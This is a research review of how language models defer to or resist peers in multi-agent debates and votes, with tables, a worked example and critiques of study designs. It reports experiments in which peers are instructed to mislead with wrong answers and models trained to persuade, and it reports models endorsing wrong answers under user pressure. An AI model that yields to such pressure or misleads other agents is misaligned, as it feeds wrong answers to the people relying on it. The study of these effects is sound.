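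Shared errors can greatly reduce the accuracy gained by voting. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested a majority vote of three models that were each right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it reached only 82.9%. When all the models make the same error, they also don't disagree, so no measure of deference detects it.

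### Ruling out other explanations

A model may change its answer just because someone asks again, as Hao and colleagues' models did in 12% to 74% of cases. GPT-4o changed 2,436 answers after seeing its peers' answers, but in 55% of those cases it also changed its answer when asked to reconsider without them. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers with peers present (48%) than without (74%), so subtracting one rate from the other would give a negative value for peer influence. The strict-conformity measure avoids this by leaving out answers the model also changed when it reconsidered alone.

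The control without a peer should use the same instruction as the condition with one, because wording alone can change how often a model switches answers. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* also checks which answer the model switches to. In 77 of 82 switches from a correct answer to a wrong one, the model gave the peer's specific wrong answer, which random instability would rarely produce.

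A stronger model's answers are also better on average, so peers may follow it because of its answers rather than its name. To separate the two, a researcher can attribute the same answer to each source in turn. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) does this with search results, showing each item once in every combination of source and position, so that neither content nor order can explain a preference. A researcher can also keep the source and change the answer. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), the same source endorses the right answer in one version of a question and the wrong answer in the other, with the wording otherwise identical.

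Researchers can also hide who gave each answer. Choi and colleagues ran debates between copies of one model, in which each copy could see its own previous answer and one peer's. Because the copies are equally able, they should on average adopt the peer's answer as often as they keep their own. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. When the researchers removed the labels showing whose answer was whose, the figures were 51% and 49%. In a mixed group, the change between labelled and unlabelled runs still measures the effect of the labels, though the two unlabelled figures may differ because the stronger model's answers may be more convincing even without its name.

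Length may also be a cause, since an argument adds text. Hao and colleagues gave models a wrong answer from a single peer, using cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 65% of cases when the peer only asserted that it was correct, and in 78% when the peer added generic text that didn't help solve the problem. The same generic text lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate from 24% to 12%. A wrong argument written for the particular question raised the rates to 87% for GPT-4o and 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it was also about 100 tokens longer than the generic text. Qian controls for length by replacing the peer's argument with neutral filler of about the same length. Tang and Lin rely most on a comparison without filler, in which two differently labelled sources give the same two-sentence argument.

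Finally, groups differ in how often their members initially disagree. Five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions, and five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 141. Counting flips per question would make DeepSeek look more independent because it had fewer chances to flip. Counting flips per disagreement avoids this, but the disagreements must also be comparable. Among GPT-4o's wrong answers that remained after reflection, 49% came from copies with no peer that had the right answer, so peers could not have corrected them.

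Differences in measurement help to explain why two studies disagree about whether models follow wrong peers more readily than right ones. Qu and colleagues found that harmful flips rose from 15.6% with a mixed group of peers to 62.9% with unanimously wrong peers, while corrective flips rose only from 32.7% with the mixed group to 51.5% with unanimously right peers. But the right answer already had three of the six votes in the mixed group, and no wrong answer had more than one, so right peers had less room to add influence. Hao and colleagues counted only cases in which a right answer was available to adopt, and adjusted for how many peers shared the model's own answer. They found that corrective adoption was more common than harmful adoption, at 33% to 24%.

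Neither result proves that models recognise right answers. A model is probably less confident in its wrong answers, and may change them more easily whatever its peer answers.

### Stated agreement and changed answers

Models often express agreement or disagreement without changing their answers. Qian had committees of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys. On each turn, a model replied to a peer, reported how far it agreed with the peer's message and gave its current answer. Qian told the model to be friendly or hostile, or didn't specify a tone. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, depending on the committee, and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But they changed their answers in only 4% to 5% of turns in two-model debates, and across all committees 92% to 97% of final answers matched the initial ones.

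Forcing models to disagree had little effect on how often recipients changed their answers. Qian privately told one model to oppose the message it was answering, then recorded how the other responded. The share of recipients that leaned towards disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but the share that changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. The opposing arguments lowered Qwen3.8-27B's rating of its own earlier position to 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.8 after neutral filler, but it usually kept its answer.

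These were questions of opinion, on which a peer could not point to a plain mistake, so the low rates may not apply to factual questions. In Hao and colleagues' study, copies of GPT-4o that had disagreed on an exam question changed 47% of their answers after seeing one another's. Ratings can also mislead, so a measure of deference should use the answers themselves. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports that models rated an answer slightly higher when the prompt attributed it to them rather than to another assistant, yet corrected every wrong answer in both cases.

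### A worked example

In this invented example, a weaker and a stronger model disagree on 200 yes-or-no questions, and the stronger one is right on 140. Models with solo accuracies of 63% and 80% would produce about this split if their errors were independent. Each model then reads the other's answer and answers again. In a separate run, each reconsiders the same questions without seeing the other's answer.

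| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Initially wrong | 140 | 60 |
| Of these, switched after reading the peer | 112 | 24 |
| Of these, switched on reflection alone | 28 | 12 |
| Initially right | 60 | 140 |
| Of these, switched after reading the peer | 42 | 42 |
| Of these, switched on reflection alone | 12 | 14 |

The measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Weaker model | Stronger model |
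|---|---|---|
| Raw flip rate | 77% | 33% |
| Corrective adoption rate, c | 80% | 40% |
| Harmful adoption rate, h | 70% | 30% |
| Difference, c − h | 10 points | 10 points |
| Difference after subtracting reflection | 10 points | 0 points |
| Ratio, c/h | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| Ratio needed to avoid losing accuracy | 0.43 | 2.33 |
| Right answers before and after | 60, then 130 | 140, then 122 |

The weaker model gains 70 right answers from its flips and the stronger one loses 18, although raw flip rates make the weaker model look far too compliant and the stronger one reasonably firm. The stronger model is the more selective of the two, with a c/h of 1.33, but it starts with so many right answers that it would need a c/h of 2.33 to break even.

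The formula for warranted deference gives the same result. The weaker model should have switched every time and the stronger one never, which would have left each with 140 right answers. The weaker model's 42 harmful flips were therefore consistent with this policy, while all 66 of the stronger model's flips violated it, including the 24 that helped.

In the no-peer run, the stronger model gave up 20% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones on reflection alone. Reading the peer's answer added 20 points to both rates, so the peer had as much influence when it was wrong as when it was right. Reflection therefore accounts for all of the stronger model's apparent 10-point tendency to yield more to right answers than to wrong ones.

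The tables leave out the influence share and the synergy gap, two measures used in research on groups. Experiments on speaking order use the influence share, which requires matching both models' final answers question by question. The synergy gap compares a whole group with its best member.

Two hundred disagreements are also too few to measure the 10-point differences between c and h reliably. Each difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily produce a result like this. A researcher would need roughly 400 disagreements for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors. That would take about 950 questions if the models disagreed as often as in this example, and more if they agreed more often.

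## Do weaker models follow stronger ones when they are wrong?

Weaker models do follow stronger ones into errors, and a wrong answer usually misleads them somewhat more when a larger model argues for it. But the experiments give little reason to think that weaker models respond to the other model's strength itself. Apparent deference can arise because many weaker models are easy to sway whoever addresses them, or because larger models write more convincing arguments, even for answers they would not have chosen.

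### How many misleading peers it takes

The most detailed evidence comes from Ko and colleagues. In their experiments, a deciding model read the opinions of five peers before answering. The misleading peers in each trial all argued for the same wrong option, each with a one-sentence rationale, while the others tried to answer correctly. In the first experiment, the deciding model and its peers were all copies of one model. The table gives the deciding model's accuracy on science and engineering exam questions with ten options.

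| Misleading peers | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma3-12B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 36.5% | 42.2% | 37.3% | 46.8% |
| 0 of 5 | 36.5% | 42.5% | 38.2% | 53.8% |
| 1 of 5 | 35.5% | 42.8% | 37.8% | 51.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 32.5% | 40.8% | 34.2% | 47.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 25.5% | 26.5% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 20.2% | 13.3% | 10.3% | 29.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 17.5% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 19.5% |

One or two misleading peers did little harm, and most of the damage began when they became a majority. Qwen2.5-7B was the least accurate of the four models when answering alone, yet it resisted five misleading peers better than Qwen2.5-14B or Gemma3-12B.

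The drop at three is more reasonable than it looks, because the deciding model had no way of knowing that some peers were lying. If it treated its own answer and the other five as equally reliable, independent votes, it should have switched once three peers agreed on a different answer, unless both remaining peers shared its own. Always choosing the peers' majority answer would have scored zero from that point on, so GPT-4o's 41.2% means it was still using its own judgement on many questions.

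The prompt also encouraged agreement. Ko and colleagues told the deciding model to integrate its peers' views, to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", and not to explain its choice. When all five peers gave the same answer, a model that followed these instructions closely could only choose that answer. The last row of the table therefore measures how closely models follow the prompt as well as how much they defer to peers.

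Models also resisted misleading peers better when the question stated the answer. Ko and colleagues used a benchmark of social stereotypes in which some passages state who did something and others do not, so the right answer is "unknown". They put o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, in the deciding role with GPT-4o peers. With five misleading peers, its accuracy on questions about race fell to 71.7% when the passage stated the answer and to 27.8% when it did not. GPT-4o in the same role scored 51.6% and 23.7%, so the reasoning model's advantage was much larger when the passage stated the answer.

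### Larger peers, longer arguments

In a second experiment, Ko and colleagues replaced the misleading peers with other models. They instructed each misleading peer to defend a given wrong answer and did not tell the deciding model which models it was reading, so a more capable peer could do more harm only through what it wrote. The table shows the deciding model's accuracy against three misleading peers, on exam questions from all subjects and on choosing the right software tool from ten.

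| Misleading peers | Qwen2.5-7B decides, exams | Qwen2.5-14B decides, exams | Qwen2.5-7B decides, tools | Qwen2.5-14B decides, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.9% | 37.4% | 69.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.6% | 31.3% | 61.4% | 58.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 22.2% | 32.0% | 63.0% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.4% | 35.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.2% | 35.1% | 65.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.8% | 31.5% | 67.9% | 58.0% |

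Misleading peers lowered scores more in every column when they were the larger Qwen model than when they were the smaller one. For the 7B model answering exam questions, replacing all three misleading 7B peers with the larger model lowered its score by 7.4 points. Going from two misleading 7B peers to three had lowered it by 6.5 points, so the larger size had about the same effect as one more misleading peer.

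The tool task shows that this effect comes from size, not accuracy. Working alone, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool 74.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B only 69.2%. Yet the 14B model's arguments misled the 7B model more than arguments from other copies of the 7B model did.

On exam questions, Qwen2.5-14B also misled both Qwen models more than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. Ko and colleagues suggest that a shared family style makes an argument more persuasive. Their Gemma results are consistent with this: three copies of Gemma3-12B lowered another copy's score on exam questions to 23.1%, while three GPT-4o peers lowered it to 27.9%. But Gemma3-12B, which is from a different family, misled the Qwen models about as much as Qwen2.5-14B did. GPT-4o may be worse at inventing support for a false answer, perhaps because of its safety training, which would explain much of the pattern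 without a family effect.

Larger peers' rationales were typically fewer than ten words longer than smaller peers', so length explains little of their advantage. To test length directly, Ko and colleagues had a single misleading peer write arguments ranging from one sentence to three paragraphs. On passages that stated the answer, the longest version lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by about ten points, from 81.4% to 71.9% on gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% on race. On exam questions, three paragraphs never lowered either Qwen model's accuracy by more than 2.7 points. A longer argument also contains more claims, so the ten-point drops may not be due to length alone.

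The style of misleading peers' arguments affected the larger model more. On exam questions, three misleading peers lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy further when they stressed their own expertise or laid out formal logic and evidence. On passages that left the answer open, those styles and emotional appeals each lowered its accuracy by up to seven points. The same styles had no consistent effect on Qwen2.5-7B and sometimes improved its accuracy.

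All of this concerns peers told to mislead. An honest stronger peer may be more persuasive when it errs, but it errs less often. Suppose a stronger peer is wrong on 20% of questions and persuades the other model in 60% of those cases, while a weaker peer is wrong on 40% and persuades it in 40% of those cases. The other model would then adopt the stronger peer's errors on 12% of questions and the weaker peer's on 16%.

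### Weak models in a wrong majority

Wu, Li and Li (2025) study honest disagreement in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* They gave teams of three models logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who may do either. Each model first assigned a role to every character. The team then discussed one character at a time, and after each discussion every model could revise the role it had assigned to that character.

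When most of the team began with the wrong role, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a weak model, ended with the right one in only 3.6% of cases, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5-mini and 34.4% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that weaker models defer to consensus without weighing the arguments.

The way the cases were coded makes this less certain. A model counted as facing a wrong majority when it belonged to that majority, so it began with the wrong answer. The 3.6% is therefore the rate at which a weak model corrected an error it shared with others, and no case involves a model giving up a right answer. A model that cannot solve the puzzle would score badly here even if it ignored its teammates.

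The result is even evidence against the idea that weak models follow strong ones. The low figure comes from a team in which Flash-Lite worked with Qwen-Turbo, a middling model, and GPT-5-nano, a strong one. If Flash-Lite and Qwen-Turbo made the same error and GPT-5-nano disagreed, Flash-Lite almost never switched to GPT-5-nano's answer. The published rate doesn't separate these cases from those in which all three models were wrong and Flash-Lite had no correct answer to switch to.

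Discussion still helped overall. The average model's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four characters and from 22.7% to 44.9% on puzzles with eight. Some of that gain may come from working through the characters one by one, which gives a model a chance to correct itself without help from the other models.

### The good argument that seemed to help less

Wu and colleagues also report what they call a strong model paradox. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of each argument from 1 to 4, then checked how the teammates did after reading the highly rated ones. On puzzles with eight characters, the teammates' "correction rate" was 80% when the argument came from GPT-5-mini and 93% when it came from GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model. They explain this by saying that weaker models can't judge the quality of an opinion.

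A simpler explanation may be that GPT-4.1-mini, the weaker adviser, had stronger teammates than GPT-5-mini. Both were teamed with Qwen-Flash, but GPT-5-mini's other teammate was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, while GPT-4.1-mini's was Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of the strongest models in the study.

Elsewhere in the paper, the correction rate is the share of models that hold the right answer after a round, including those that already had it. If it means the same here, a more accurate teammate raises the rate whether or not the argument improves its answers. If Qwen-Flash did equally well in both teams and each teammate contributed the same number of cases, the whole 13-point gap would follow from Gemini-2.5-Flash being right 26 points more often than Flash-Lite. That difference is plausible, since the two were 31 points apart when they started in a wrong majority.

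The figures are consistent with weak models making poor use of good arguments, but they don't support the idea that a strong author makes a good argument less effective. A fair test would keep the same two teammates, show them equally sound arguments from each author, and count only the teammates who began with a wrong answer.

### Persuasion in pairs

Pairwise experiments vary the persuader and the listener separately. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models persuade one another, three of them with their reasoning mode both on and off. On factual questions, the study kept only cases in which the listener started with the right answer, so every successful persuasion replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Almost every persuader changed weaker listeners' answers more often than stronger listeners' answers. The persuader's own strength had much less effect.

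The way the questions were selected may explain part of the listeners' weakness. A larger share of a weak model's right answers are lucky guesses, which it has little reason to defend. If a model knows some answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest, about 22% of its right answers are guesses at 60% accuracy, compared with about 4% at 90% accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also tested why reasoning models are more persuasive when they share their reasoning. They convinced their listeners in 46.3% of cases when they sent only their finished argument, and in 65.8% when they also sent the reasoning that preceded it. But the success rate was 62.3% with meaningless filler of the same length, and 70.9% with the conclusion repeated. Any model can produce filler and repetition, which may be one reason why the persuader's ability mattered so little. Content still had some effect, because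 success fell to 32.4% when the researchers substituted another model's reasoning on the same question.

A weaker model can stop a stronger model's error from spreading when it relays the argument to another model. On factual questions, Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B in 54.2% of cases when it argued directly, but in only 19.6% when Llama-3-8B relayed the argument in its own words. Presumably, a weaker intermediary would also lose some of the stronger model's good arguments. On questions of opinion, some relayed arguments worked slightly better than direct ones.

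The correct option was always A and the persuader's target always D, so a preference for certain answer positions could affect the rates. Reversing the two positions in another run changed the absolute figures but not the pattern across models.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that the persuader mattered more once it could send several messages. The study measured, on a seven-point scale, how far a listener moved towards a contested claim. The table compares a small model, the same model after training to persuade, and the far more capable DeepSeek-R1.

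| Persuader | Llama-3.1-8B listens, 1 message | Llama-3.1-8B listens, 3 messages | Mistral-7B listens, 1 message | Mistral-7B listens, 3 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.01 | 0.21 | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained to persuade | 0.03 | 0.38 | 1.45 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 | 1.48 | 1.81 |

Mistral-7B shifted substantially in response to both models. A single message from the 3B model moved it by 1.21 points, and one from DeepSeek-R1 moved it only 0.27 points more. Llama-3.1-8B barely responded to single messages, but over three messages it moved six times as far for DeepSeek-R1 as for the untrained small model. The two listeners are similar in size, so size alone would not have predicted which was easier to persuade. Training also made the small model's single messages almost as persuasive to Mistral as DeepSeek-R1's, which shows that a model can become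 more persuasive without becoming comparably capable. However, the messages were about matters of opinion, which had no right answer.

### Susceptibility does not fall steadily with size

Larger models were not always harder to persuade in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), which suggests that pliability isn't just a lack of ability. Roy tested four sizes of Qwen1.5. Models playing invented characters read arguments about propagandistic statements, and Roy compared their stated beliefs before and after. The 7B model's beliefs shifted most, the 1.8B model's shifted less, and the 14B model's hardly shifted at all. The persuader's size made little difference, and a larger persuader was sometimes slightly less effective.

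Roy's measure captures how much a belief changed but not in which direction, so a model that reacted against an argument would also count as persuaded. The smallest model may have resisted because it took in little of what it read, rather than because it held its answer firmly.

The same pattern appears when the adviser is a tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave language models access to a graph neural network, a specialised classifier for linked data. Agents built on 3B and 7B models gave the tool's answer at least 96% of the time. A 1.5B model did so 60% of the time and lost accuracy when it gave a different answer. The 7B agent lost more by following the tool than the 3B agent did, because it had better alternatives that it did not use. Very small models may be unable to follow advice consistently, while somewhat larger ones follow it too closely.

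### What a model can check

Most of these experiments used models that are now at least a year old. The closest test on 2026 models replaces the peer with a user, so it may partly measure sycophancy. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models a question and then pressed a wrong answer on them for three turns. The models included GLM-5.2, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, all with reasoning switched off.

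The researchers distinguished between yielding on puzzles a model could solve alone and yielding on puzzles it could not, which accuracy figures mix together. Each model answered every puzzle once at the start of 13 different conversations, before any pressure. For each conversation, the researchers used the model's other twelve opening answers to classify the puzzle as solvable for that model if at least 80% were right, and unsolvable if at most 20% were. On difficult puzzles, the models ended up endorsing the wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations when the puzzle was solvable for them and in 35.5% when it was unsolvable.

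Models also adopted the wrong answer more often when it was harder to check. They adopted it in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue was enough to refute it, and in 29.7% when refuting it took at least four. Two of the models were retested with maximum reasoning, and their rates on the difficult puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

These rates could make a weaker model look deferential even if it took no account of the other side's ability. If one model can solve half the questions and another can solve 90%, and the same two rates apply to both, the first would yield 19.5% of the time and the second 6.7%. Most of the first model's yielding would also be on questions it couldn't solve, where it had no right answer to lose.

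The fall to zero seems to conflict with Ko and colleagues' result for o4-mini, which reasoned and still yielded to five peers. The tasks may explain the difference, because a logic puzzle contains everything needed to refute a wrong answer, while a passage that leaves the answer open offers little to check. The peers in Ko and colleagues' study also gave reasons, and the prompt asked for an answer based on them.

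Some models can be misled by a skilled opponent even when they are able to check its claims. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. Because the debaters were equally strong, the judge could not simply defer to the stronger one and had to weigh their arguments. GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although chance could explain a drop of that size (p = 0.068).

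### Telling the three explanations apart

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) makes the most direct case that weaker models defer to stronger ones. GPT-3.5-turbo gave way to the more capable GPT-4.1-nano in 74% to 78% of cases, whether the prompt gave it high or low status. The paper interprets this as a sign that models have some implicit sense of their relative abilities, which a status label cannot override. But the rate would be just as steady if GPT-3.5-turbo gave way equally often to a copy of itself, or if it was responding to better-written answers.

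An experiment could separate the explanations by using questions the weaker model reliably solves alone and having a peer defend the same wrong answer throughout. It would separately vary the author of the argument and the accuracy record that the prompt attributes to the peer.

| Explanation | Wrong answer with no argument or record | Stronger model's argument replaces a weaker one's | Better record attached to the same argument |
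|---|---|---|---|
| General pliability | Frequent adoption | No change | No change |
| Pull of the argument | Rare adoption | More adoption | No change |
| Deference to strength | Rare adoption | No change if the record stays the same | More adoption |

All three may operate at once, and the size of each change would then show how much each contributes. The experiment also needs cases where the peer is right, because pliability and trust in a good record would both make a model adopt the peer's answer more often, whether that answer is right or wrong.

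Existing results fill in parts of this table. Ko and colleagues hid the peers' identities and varied which model wrote the arguments. Arguments written by larger models did more damage, so the argument itself has an influence. For the first column, Hao and colleagues compared wrong answers that were merely asserted with wrong answers that were argued for. In the cases they tested, a bare assertion had most of the effect of a full argument, both with GPT-4o and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, which suggests general pliability. The last column requires telling a model something about its peer. Experiments with titles and credentials address it only partly, because they don't show the model how accurate its peer has been.

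Someone building a mixed group can easily run the test in the first column on their own models. If the weaker model often adopts wrong answers given without reasoning, even on questions it can solve, a more accurate partner will expose it to fewer errors but won't make it less likely to accept them. In that case, it is safer to have the weaker model commit to an answer and check it before it sees any other model's answer.

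## Do stronger models give way to weaker ones?

Stronger models sometimes abandon a right answer after reading weaker peers' answers, but a mixed group's final score is a poor guide to how often this happens. The group may score lower than its best member because that member changed its answer, or because it kept its answer but the weaker members outvoted it or didn't adopt its answer.

### Outvoted or persuaded

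Wynn and colleagues formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, and the researchers repeated this with five random seeds. They scored each group by majority vote, first on the initial answers and again after two rounds of discussion. The best member's solo score minus the first vote's score measures the accuracy lost by counting the weaker members' votes. Any further drop in the second vote came from the discussion.

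The largest loss for GPT-4o-mini's groups came on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone. A group of GPT-4o-mini and two copies of Mistral-7B scored 65.8% by vote before discussion and 58.8% after it. So about 70% of the loss (16.8 of 23.8 points) occurred before any model read another's answer.

| Group | MMLU, vote | MMLU, after discussion | School maths, vote | School maths, after discussion |
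|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 82.6 ± 2.1 | – | 93.2 ± 1.8 | – |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 82.6 ± 3.2 | 81.0 ± 3.0 | 93.6 ± 0.8 | 94.6 ± 1.3 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 82.8 ± 2.7 | 80.8 ± 2.8 | 93.4 ± 1.3 | 93.0 ± 1.3 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 65.0 ± 2.3 | 68.0 ± 2.2 | 88.4 ± 1.3 | 92.8 ± 1.7 |
| One of each | 57.8 ± 3.1 | 63.4 ± 2.1 | 86.8 ± 0.9 | 90.2 ± 1.2 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 58.8 ± 1.2 | 90.2 ± 0.8 | 87.8 ± 1.9 |

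Mistral got about 34% right on both benchmarks, yet two Mistral votes lowered the group's score by 16.8 points on MMLU and only 3.0 on mathematics. Two wrong models outvote a right one only if they choose the same wrong answer, which happens easily with four options and rarely when the answer can be any number. Most three-way splits on mathematics must also have gone to GPT-4o-mini's answer, because random tie-breaking could not have given the group more than about 79%.

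GPT-4o-mini had no good reason to yield to the two Mistrals. In the weighted vote for four options, its MMLU accuracy gives it a weight of 2.66, compared with a combined 0.87 for the Mistrals. Two Llamas, each 55.6% accurate, have a combined weight of 2.65, so if their errors were independent, their shared answer would be about as likely to be right as GPT-4o-mini's. But copies of one model share many errors, so GPT-4o-mini should usually have kept its answer there too.

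The group with two Mistrals lost a further seven points in discussion, but that doesn't prove that GPT-4o-mini gave way. The two Mistrals could have started with different wrong answers and then agreed on one, outvoting GPT-4o-mini even if it never changed its answer. Groups with two copies of GPT-4o-mini are a cleaner test because, when both copies start with the right answer, the group can lose it only if at least one of them changes its answer. Across all three benchmarks, discussion changed these groups' scores by between −2.2 and +1.0 points, and every change was smaller than its standard error.

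Wynn and colleagues conclude that discussion can hurt performance even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Their evidence comes mainly from groups containing Llama. Two Llamas and one weaker Mistral lost 8.0 points on commonsense questions, 8.2 on MMLU and 6.8 on mathematics. But three Llamas also lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points on the same benchmarks, so about half of the loss occurred even without a weaker model.

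Discussion raised the score in six of the 21 combinations of mixed group and benchmark. The largest gains were 5.6 points on MMLU for the group with one of each model and 4.4 on mathematics for GPT-4o-mini with two Llamas. If the two votes were independent, only the mathematics gains for these two groups would exceed two standard errors. Four of the 15 losses would also exceed two standard errors. All four were in groups with Mistral, and only one was in a group that also included GPT-4o-mini. Both votes used the same questions, so the true uncertainty may be smaller. Of the 15 final scores from groups that included GPT-4o-mini, one was higher than GPT-4o-mini's solo score, by 1.4 points.

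The same study also counts individual changes of answer. Changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right, and models that had kept a right answer in the first round were less able to keep it in the second. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither peer shared it. On mathematics, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral abandoned right answers in that situation far less often than Llama, the middling model, so strength alone doesn't predict how well a model keeps a right answer. A right answer that no peer shares is also more likely to be a guess, or to belong to a hard question. Without a run in which models reconsidered alone, the counts can't separate changes caused by peers from changes the models would have made anyway.

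### A stronger model with an ally

*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) uses a better control. It compares a group of two stronger models and one weaker model with a group of three copies of the stronger model. Both groups held simultaneous discussions, so subtracting the uniform group's change from the mixed group's removes the effect of revision alone.

The peer was weaker by 3.5 to 9.7 points on mathematics in three pairings: Gemma-3-12B with Qwen-7B, Qwen-7B with Llama-8B, and Gemini-Flash with GPT-4.1. After one exchange, the stronger models ended on average 0.5 points above the uniform groups. Weaker peers raised the stronger models' rate of harmful flips by only 0.8 points and their rate of corrective flips by 7.3 points.

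Gemma-3-12B gave way much more often on open questions that require combining several facts, where Qwen-7B was 10.8 points less accurate. Its rate of harmful flips rose by 9.3 points and its rate of corrective flips by 9.7. The two nearly cancelled out, for a gain of 1.2 points. Counting only the harmful flips would make it look as if the weaker peer was damaging the stronger model.

The researchers also instructed the peer to defend a wrong answer. A weaker peer raised the rate of harmful flips by an average of 0.4 points in mathematics and 2.7 on the open questions. A stronger peer raised it by an average of 10.2 points across six pairings. Only three pairings had a weaker peer, which is too few for a firm conclusion, and each of those groups included another copy of the stronger model. A lone stronger model facing two weaker ones, as in the keyway example with Gemini, is in a harder position.

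### Experts who lose the argument

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, test whether a team performs as well as its best member. They measure the synergy gap, the percentage by which a team's score falls short of its best member's, or of the score from a stated ideal use of all its members. Unlike the debates above, their teams of four talk freely for four rounds in random order, and the majority final answer becomes the team's answer.

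Three of their tasks come from psychology experiments on human groups. In two of them, members rank 15 items by their value for survival, after a crash on the moon in one and a yacht fire at sea in the other. In the third, they rank four candidates for student president. The researchers made one member the expert by giving it notes the others lacked, such as a specialist's reasoning about each item's usefulness. A ranking's error is the total distance of its items from their correct positions, so an item placed third that belongs first adds two.

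The teams were all Claude 3.5 Haiku, all GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. The expert was stronger in the sense that it scored higher alone, but its advantage came from its information rather than from general ability. The table gives average errors, so lower is better.

| Task | One expert alone | Team of four experts | One expert in team, not named | One expert in team, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
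| Moon survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so discussion itself did not make the rankings worse. Errors grew when only one member had the notes. Telling the group which member had them helped noticeably only in the student election, which suggests that the main difficulty was making use of the expert rather than identifying it.

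This result is more striking because Pappu and colleagues had told team members to adopt the expert's complete ranking as a baseline, to change it only for a clear reason and to avoid averaging. They then searched automatically for a better prompt for the moon task. The best one, an instruction to copy the expert exactly, reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6.

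Part of the shortfall may come from the voting rule. Fifteen items can be ranked in so many ways that the members' final lists may all differ slightly. No list then has a majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. An expert that never changed its ranking could therefore lose to one of three colleagues that had only partly adopted that ranking. The scores alone don't show whether experts gave way, but the transcripts contain some evidence that they did.

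In one discussion of the moon task, a member without the notes wanted to move a portable heating unit up to seventh place. The expert refused, because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. Another member then praised the expert's point and proposed eighth place as a compromise, one position below the original suggestion.

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such turns in about 30 conversations per task. It labeled turns by members without the notes as deferring to the expert or proposing a middle position, and turns by experts as holding firm or accommodating the others. Two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with 94% of the labels. The table shows how the number of each kind of turn correlated with the gap between the team's error and the expert's. A positive figure means that more such turns went with a worse result.

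| Behaviour | Moon survival | Lost at sea | Student president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others defer to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Others propose a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert holds firm | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert accommodates the others | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

In two of the tasks, teams did worse when experts made concessions and when others proposed compromises. All four correlations were weak in the yacht task, and the one for firmness had the opposite sign. The correlations also can't show that conceding or compromising caused the worse results, because a team that starts far from the expert's ranking has more to argue about, which would produce both more compromises and a larger final error.

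The gap grew with team size in all three tasks, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.59 across teams of two, four and eight. Pappu and colleagues suggest that each extra member adds pressure to compromise. But every team had only one expert, whose share of the votes fell from a half to an eighth as teams grew, so the gap would probably have grown even without that pressure.

Results varied more when the researchers divided the notes among all four members. They compared the team with a single model that had all the notes. Telling the team who knew what cut the gap from 66% to 17% in the student election but left it at about 110% in the moon task. Since no team member had all the notes, these figures measure how well the team pooled its information, not whether it followed its best member.

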